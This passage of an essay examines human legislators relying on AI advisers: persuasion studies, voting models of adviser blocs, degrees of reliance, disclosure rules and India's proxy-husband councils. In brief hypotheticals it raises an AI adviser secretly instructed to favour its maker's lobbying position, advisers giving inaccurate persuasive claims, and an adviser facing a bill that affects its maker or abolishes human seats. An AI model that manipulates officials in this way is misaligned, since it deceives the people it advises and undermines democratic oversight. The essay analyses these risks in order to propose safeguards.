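Other AI candidacies have done no better. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that talked to voters about policy while local people helped decide what Endacott would support. He got 179 votes. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which artists founded in 2022, had a chatbot as its leader and a programme based on the writings of fringe parties. It never collected enough signatures to appear on the ballot. Victor Miller went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions. He won about 3% of the primary vote.

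These candidates told voters what they intended to do, and voters rejected them. Legislators who just consult a chatbot before a vote don't need anyone's approval, and may not notice how much the chatbot influences them.

### Whether AI advice changes political judgement

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion involve members of the public. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, talked to a model that researchers had told to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

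Talking to GPT-4o for several minutes changed people's opinions by about 41% more than reading a short argument it wrote. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. A legislator might consider such an argument carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because its facts were wrong.

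Chatbots seem to change opinions about candidates less in some countries than in others. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points. Legislators who have defended a position for years may be more like the Trump voters than like people who have never thought about the issue.

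A legislator's AI adviser would normally be instructed to answer questions or help with drafting, not to persuade, but it might be biased without anyone having intended it. Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which. In one task, each participant played a mayor and divided a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Their choices moved towards the chatbot's bias, even when it favoured the other party.

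Help with writing can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested continuations favouring one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without help, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. In two further experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024) found that warning participants about the bias did not remove its effect on their attitudes. Both teams measured attitudes soon after the writing, so it is unclear how long the change lasts.

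These results make AI-written speeches somewhat more worrying, because a member who lets an assistant draft a speech may come to believe more of it. But the participants wrote a short text for a small payment, usually about a topic on which they had no public record. If a legislator's position changes, colleagues, party officials and journalists will ask why.

Experience in government may offer some protection against over-reliance on AI. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to decide whether a school should renew teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the last of three experiments, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. These officials may have been unusually wary, because the Dutch tax authority had recently caused a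 scandal by wrongly accusing thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an algorithm. The finding also may not apply to chatbots, which can answer objections, because the algorithm in the study gave a score.

There is less reason to think winning an election makes people immune. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) tested sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel on decision problems and found them at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common errors, such as preferring an option because it was described as the status quo. An adviser could exploit this without making a false claim by describing a bill as continuing current policy.

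Information can also change how legislators vote on bills. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House of Representatives the results for their own districts. The legislators who received them were more likely to vote the way their district wanted. No AI was involved, and the effect was arguably good for democracy. But an AI that summarises constituents' letters would provide the same kind of information, and a mistake in the summary could change a vote.

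### How many members an adviser would need

An adviser can affect whether a bill passes without influencing a majority of legislators. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes to pass in a 100-member chamber. A bloc of members always votes as the same adviser recommends, and everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

With 10 members in the bloc, the other 90 give a bill 45 votes on average. A bill the adviser supports needs only 41 votes from them, and coin tosses will produce at least that many about 83% of the time.

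| Members who follow the adviser | Chance that a bill it supports passes | Chance that a bill it opposes fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 66% | 73% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% |
| 20 | 98% | 99% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The adviser does slightly better when it opposes a bill, because a tie also defeats it. The share of members it needs falls as the chamber grows, because a large number of coin tosses tends to split almost evenly. In a chamber of 650, a bloc of 25, with less than 4% of the seats, would pass the bills it supported about 83% of the time.

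These figures exaggerate the adviser's power in most real parliaments, because members vote with their parties rather than at random. If a governing party has 55 members who vote together and the adviser's bloc has 10, the bloc loses whenever it disagrees with the government.

If everyone outside the bloc instead belonged to one of two equal parties, and each party tossed one coin to decide how all its members voted, a bloc of 40 would face two parties of 30. It would lose only when both parties opposed it, which would happen a quarter of the time, so its success rate would be 75% rather than almost 100%. A bloc of 2 would do just as well, because two parties of 49 would each need it to reach 51. The coin-toss model therefore understates the power of a tiny bloc in a closely divided chamber.

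The bloc might also be less united than assumed in the table. Two members who use the same AI may ask different questions, and chatbots often adapt their answers to what users seem to believe. A socialist and a conservative could both follow the AI's advice faithfully and still vote against each other. This is less likely on a technical bill that neither has an opinion about.

An adviser can also have much the same effect without anyone obeying it. If members again vote by individual coin toss, but all 100 consult the adviser and it raises each one's chance of supporting a bill from 50% to 55%, the bill passes about 82% of the time, almost as often as with 10 obedient members. The persuasion experiments don't show that AI could do this, since a 5-point change in opinion may not change the chance of voting for a bill by 5 points. If it could, each member might still have weighed the advice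 and made a real decision, in which case none of the seats would be only nominally human.

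## Rules for members who rely on AI advisers

A member who always votes as an AI adviser recommends would satisfy any rule about bodies, birth or brain implants. The legislature could disqualify the member, regulate the use of AI advice or let voters decide. The choice depends on how much of the decision the member has handed to the AI and whether anyone can prove it.

### Five degrees of reliance

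| Degree of reliance | What the member does | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Asks for facts, precedents or a summary of a bill | Chat logs, accounts from staff |
| Drafting | Has the adviser write a speech or amendment | Earlier versions of the text and, less reliably, AI detectors |
| Recommendation | Asks how to vote and compares the answer with their own view | A note of that view from before the advice |
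| Routine acceptance | Votes as the adviser recommends without forming a view | Repeated switches to the adviser's position, admissions |
| Binding promise | Undertakes to vote as the adviser says, whatever it says | A contract, a campaign pledge, software with access to the member's voting device |

A member starts deferring to an AI adviser when they routinely accept its advice, because from then on their own judgement can't change the result. But the adviser's influence doesn't always grow with the member's reliance, since a member who asks only for a summary could still vote the wrong way if the summary omits an important clause.

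Voting records can't show where a member belongs on this scale. Suppose Lena and Omar each cast 200 votes in a year and vote as the adviser recommends 190 times. Before asking for advice, both write down how they would vote. Lena's notes match the adviser's recommendation 188 times, and she switches in 2 of the other 12 cases. Omar's notes match it 110 times, and he switches in 80 of the other 90. Omar is probably deferring, although he might be a new member with a lot to learn.

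If a chamber made such notes compulsory and punished people like Omar, members would soon ask the adviser what to write in them. The notes would work better in training. Airport scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a bag to check that staff are paying attention. A chamber could similarly have an adviser recommend mock bills with obvious flaws. Members should get their results privately, or their opponents would use them in campaigns.

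### Staff, whips and lobbyists

Members already rely on human advisers, and some members barely read the bills they vote on. Luke Evans, a British Conservative who gave Parliament's first AI-written speech in 2022, accepts AI help with simple tasks. But he told PoliticsHome, in *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI To Do Their Jobs*, that he would worry about anyone using it to "outsource either opinions or ideas to a computer". Anyone who shares his worry has to explain why it is better for members to get their opinions from a researcher or a party.

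A single AI system could advise 40 members, and an update could change its advice to all of them overnight. A human researcher may also know a bill far better than the member does and tell the member how to vote, but a hundred members employ hundreds of staff, who disagree with one another and make different mistakes.

Party whips coordinate votes on an even larger scale. Since 1985, India's constitution has allowed members to lose their seats for voting against their party's instructions without permission. Defenders of party discipline can reply that a party, unlike the company that trained an AI adviser, stands for election under its own name, so voters can punish it next time. This reply fails if the party leader defers to an AI. In a party with 55 members, an adviser that the leader always obeys could control all 55 votes, even if the other 54 members had never used it. Rules about AI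 advisers should therefore also cover whips' offices.

Lobbyists are open about wanting something, and another lobbyist often argues the other side. A company whose AI advises members may also lobby them on AI regulation. If it instructed its model to favour its own position, members would receive lobbying that looked like neutral advice. The law could require AI companies to declare such instructions in the register that lists their lobbyists.

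### The free mandate

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. The legal version of this idea is the free mandate, under which nobody can give a legislator binding instructions. Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law says that members of its parliament are "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience".

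A German member who had promised to follow a machine could therefore break the promise and keep the seat. Petra Kelly did something similar in the 1980s. The Greens expected their members to hand over their seats halfway through the term, but she refused and stayed in parliament.

But the free mandate also protects a member who keeps such a promise. If their conscience tells them to trust the adviser, no court can order them to use their own judgement. Burke's principle is more demanding because it makes using one's judgement a duty. He objected to obeying even his own voters, so he would hardly have approved of a member obeying unelected software.

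A member who promises to obey an AI adviser for five years doesn't know which wars or emergencies it will have to decide on. The member might argue that choosing a good adviser is itself an exercise of judgement, like choosing a surgeon, but a patient knows what the operation is for.

Burke also thought that legislators should decide after hearing the debate. A colleague can't persuade a member who has promised to obey an adviser, however good the argument. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, made a related point in November 2026 when she told members that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for debating with colleagues, according to *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026).

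### Husbands who run village councils

India has decades of experience with people who hold reserved seats while someone else makes the decisions. A 1992 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council seats for women, and many states have since raised the share to half. Women now hold about 1.5 million local council seats, nearly 47% of the total. In some villages, a woman heads the council but her husband runs it. People call him the *sarpanch pati* or *pradhan pati*, roughly "village head's husband".

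A government committee drew on workshops, village visits and a study of 16 states to report on the practice in the Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *Transforming Women's Representation and Role in Panchayati Raj Institutions* (2025). The practice was most common in northern, north-western and central India, rarer in the south and north-east, and almost non-existent in Kerala. The committee gave much of the credit to women's self-help groups, whose members learn to run meetings and handle money before they stand for office.

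Many of the women in reserved seats depended on men for practical reasons. Few had a vehicle, and the committee noted that it is hard to criticise a contractor's work after accepting a lift from him. The seats also rotate between villages, so a woman often has to leave just as she is learning the job. Members of a human-only chamber might likewise come to depend on AI advisers if they had few staff and short terms. Paying for human researchers could do more to prevent this than punishing members who rely on AI.

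Punjab tried banning male relatives from official meetings, but some wrote the women's answers in advance or messaged the women during the meeting. A ban on AI advisers in the chamber would be just as easy to get around.

The committee recommended that men who interfere be fined and forfeit a bond. It also suggested ombudspersons, confidential helplines and rewards for whistleblowers. The government accepted its recommendations, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament. These penalties mainly target the husband, which is sensible because the woman may be his victim. A human-only chamber could likewise punish a company that paid or threatened members to make them follow its adviser. But if a member freely chose to obey an AI, there might be nobody to punish except the member.

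One other recommendation was a minimum level of schooling for council heads, which would exclude some of the women the seats are meant to help. An examination for human legislators could have the same effect. Another recommendation was an AI service that would privately answer women's questions about law and government in their own languages. A woman who could ask an AI what a budget rule meant would no longer need to ask her husband, so an AI adviser can also make a member more independent.

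### What changed when women held the seats

In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo tested whether reserving council headships for women changed what councils did. They studied 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a district of Rajasthan. Officials had reserved every third headship for a woman, choosing from lists ordered by an old serial number. This made the choice effectively random, so any large difference between reserved and unreserved councils was probably due to the reservation.

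Chattopadhyay and Duflo recorded men's and women's requests to the councils to find out what each group wanted. Water made up 31% of women's requests for public works in West Bengal and 17% of men's. Women there also asked for better roads more often than men, but in Rajasthan men asked more often. The table compares what councils did over about two years.

| Outcome | Head's post reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
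|---|---|---|
| Water facilities built or repaired per village, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Water facilities built or repaired per hamlet, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Roads in good condition, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Roads in good condition, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |

Women leaders provided more water in both West Bengal and Rajasthan. Roads were better under women in West Bengal but worse in Rajasthan, which matches what women in each place had asked for. This is good evidence that women's priorities caused the difference, because if women had just been more energetic leaders, roads should have improved in both places.

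Yet 43% of the women in reserved posts in West Bengal said their husbands helped them, while only 13% of the men in unreserved posts had help from their wives. Adjusting for this and other differences between the leaders hardly changed the results, although Chattopadhyay and Duflo warn that such adjustments can mislead because the reservation affected who became a leader. Help could also mean as little as a lift to a meeting or as much as complete control.

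Reserved seats can therefore achieve something even when many of the members who hold them rely on others. It is less clear that this applies to human members who rely on AI. A husband who advises his wife drinks the same water as she does and hears about it if the pump breaks, but an AI adviser might have no such connection to the member's life. A human-only chamber could check for this problem by comparing its decisions with what humans ask for. If humans kept asking for cleaner air and the chamber kept voting for more data centres, that would be a reason to investigate, even if every member had followed the rules.

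### Disclosure

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) represents 183 national parliaments. Its *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* advise that AI should support human decisions without replacing them, and that parliaments should be clear about when and how they use it. The IPU's *Human autonomy and oversight* describes several kinds of supervision. In the strictest, a human mediates every decision the system makes. A member who always obeys an AI adviser could formally meet this standard, because a human still casts the vote.

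European Parliament staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members don't have to say when AI helped with an amendment, question or speech, according to Stanciuc. Officials are preparing new guidelines after a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. In one case, the Parliament's lawyers spent two days proving that an AI tool had given a member wrong legal advice. The Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to make the new guidelines binding on members.

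Labels will become less useful as more people use AI. The politician Barry Andrews used AI to help write the draft covered in The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026). If nearly every document carries the same label, voters can't tell a member who used AI to check spelling from one who asked it how to vote.

A better rule would require members to publish any recommendation they receive on a recorded vote, along with the name of the adviser and who pays for it. Voters could then see whether 40 members were following the same system. A member could still secretly consult a chatbot at home, but a whistleblower or a leaked log could later expose them. Unlike a complete ban, the rule would also let members use AI legitimately.

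Some people would prefer a ban. The Canadian Liberal Greg Fergus told The Canadian Press that he doesn't think AI is a good tool for members who are supposed to represent their constituents. But a ban would remove tools that disabled members need. In PoliticsHome's *AI has given me back my voice* (2026), a contributor credits AI with restoring their voice. Mike Reader, a Labour MP who uses ChatGPT for casework, told PoliticsHome that he gets more than 500 emails a week. Without AI, he might need more staff or leave more emails unanswered.

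### Bans on delegation, and votes without AI

A narrower law could void any contract to follow an AI adviser, ban payments to members for obeying one, and stop software from casting votes directly. A member could still informally promise to follow an adviser, and a party could refuse to nominate anyone who broke such a promise. But the law would leave members legally free to change their minds. If an adviser that controlled 40 votes recommended abolishing elections, some of those members would probably refuse, and no sponsor could sue them.

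The chamber could also provide its own adviser. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that gives members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. Running the models on the Parliament's own computers helps protect confidential files, but the companies still decide how to train them. With a publicly owned adviser, whoever controls the chamber's administration might also control the advice. To reduce this risk, a cross-party board could approve the adviser's instructions and publish every change.

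The adviser could also decline to recommend votes, just as the Congressional Research Service in the United States analyses bills for members of both parties without telling them which to support. But members who wanted a recommendation could still get one from a private chatbot.

For a few decisions, such as going to war, the chamber might require members to prepare without AI. They could spend two days in a building without outside communications, reading printed evidence and questioning human experts. Cardinals accept similar isolation when they elect a pope. Members could still arrive with prepared answers, as in Punjab. The chamber could make this harder by introducing some evidence and amendments only after isolation began, though an AI adviser might have given members general rules for anything new.

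Isolated members, however, might miss a mistake that an AI would have caught in seconds, and a mistake about a war could kill people. It would be safer to let members use AI to check facts until the day before, and to exempt assistive devices that the chamber's engineers had inspected.

### Splitting members among several advisers

Any single AI adviser is less dangerous if members use different ones. Suppose again that a bill needs 51 votes in a 100-member chamber, and that 40 members always follow an AI while the other 60 vote by coin toss. If all 40 follow the same adviser, a bill it supports is almost certain to pass.

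Now suppose the 40 members are split evenly among four independent advisers, each equally likely to support or oppose a bill. If one adviser supports a bill, its 10 followers vote for it, and the other 90 members need to supply 41 more votes for it to pass.

| Other advisers that support the bill | Chance of this | Votes needed from the 60 | Chance that the bill then passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 41 | 0.3% |
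| One | 37.5% | 31 | 45% |
| Two | 37.5% | 21 | 99% |
| Three | 12.5% | 11 | Almost 100% |

Multiplying the chances in each row and adding the results gives about 67%, which is well above the 46% chance of a bill passing if all 100 members tossed coins, but far below near certainty. With just two advisers, each with 20 followers, one adviser's success rate would fall to about 72%.

The calculation assumes that the advisers give independent advice. Four products with different names may run on the same base model, the large trained system that companies adapt for particular uses. If all four always gave the same advice, the 40 members would again vote as one bloc. If they gave the same advice on half of bills and independent advice on the rest, one adviser's success rate would be about 83%.

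Buying models from different companies only partly prevents advisers from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A chamber should therefore test how often its advisers agree on past and mock bills, particularly when they are wrong, before treating them as competitors. Members may also all choose whichever adviser is best, and the chamber can't easily prevent that.

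### The case for deference

The best argument for deference to AI advisers is that human members would be outmatched without it. Digital legislators in the rest of the parliament might read a 2,000-page bill in a minute and find the one clause that harms humans. If human members missed that clause because they insisted on thinking for themselves, they would let down the people who elected them.

Suppose a member can tell whether a bill is good for humans 60% of the time, and an AI adviser can tell 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 42% of bills, and the adviser will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A member who always overruled the adviser when they disagreed would therefore usually make the wrong choice.

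But a chamber can judge bills more accurately than its individual members do. If 100 members each judge a good bill correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the bill gets at least 51 votes about 97% of the time. If they all follow the adviser, it passes only 90% of the time. This holds only if members are right more often than not. If a good but highly technical bill misled most people, each member might be right only 45% of the time, and the bill would pass just 13% of the time. Real members also share parties and sources, so their mistakes are not independent. Deferring to the adviser is therefore easier to defend on technical bills than on questions that members understand.

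The 90% figure also assumes that someone can check the adviser's answers. People can eventually find out whether a flood barrier held. A judgement about how much freedom to give up for safety is much harder to score, because humans disagree about the right answer. And a good record on flood barriers doesn't show how an adviser would handle a bill that affected its maker or abolished the human-only chamber.

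AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) is hopeful about AI systems that vote on citizens' behalf, but warns that people form political preferences partly by discussing and arguing about them, and could lose the ability to do so if they leave it to an AI. The warning mostly concerns voters, but legislators who had deferred to an AI adviser for 20 years might also be too out of practice to notice when it started to fail.

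One compromise would be to let AI do tasks, such as checking whether an amendment contradicts an existing law, but leave governing, such as deciding whether to go to war, to the members. Some work falls between the two. Sorting 3,000 amendments into those worth debating and those to ignore looks like a task, but it may determine much of the outcome. A chamber that let AI do the sorting should at least allow any member to bring a rejected amendment to debate.

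### Whether to disqualify a member who always obeys

If the human seats exist to protect people who need food and clean air, voters might reasonably choose a member who promises to follow an AI adviser they trust. They can remove the member if the advice turns out to be bad. If the seats exist so that humans make certain decisions, the voters of one constituency can't waive that requirement for everyone else, just as they couldn't elect a digital mind.

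Even then, disqualifying members for routinely accepting AI advice would be a mistake. A majority could accuse any opponent who voted predictably, and the accused would have to prove that they had thought independently. Many loyal party members would struggle to do so.

A binding arrangement is much easier to prove. The chamber could require every member to declare, when they take their seat, that no contract, payment or software controls their vote. If inspectors found such an arrangement, the member would lose their vote until they ended it, and would lose their seat if they refused.

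Under these rules, a member could follow an AI adviser on every vote and keep the seat, as long as they did so freely, published its recommendations and could stop following it at any time. At the next election, an opponent could cite the worst of those recommendations and ask why the member followed it.
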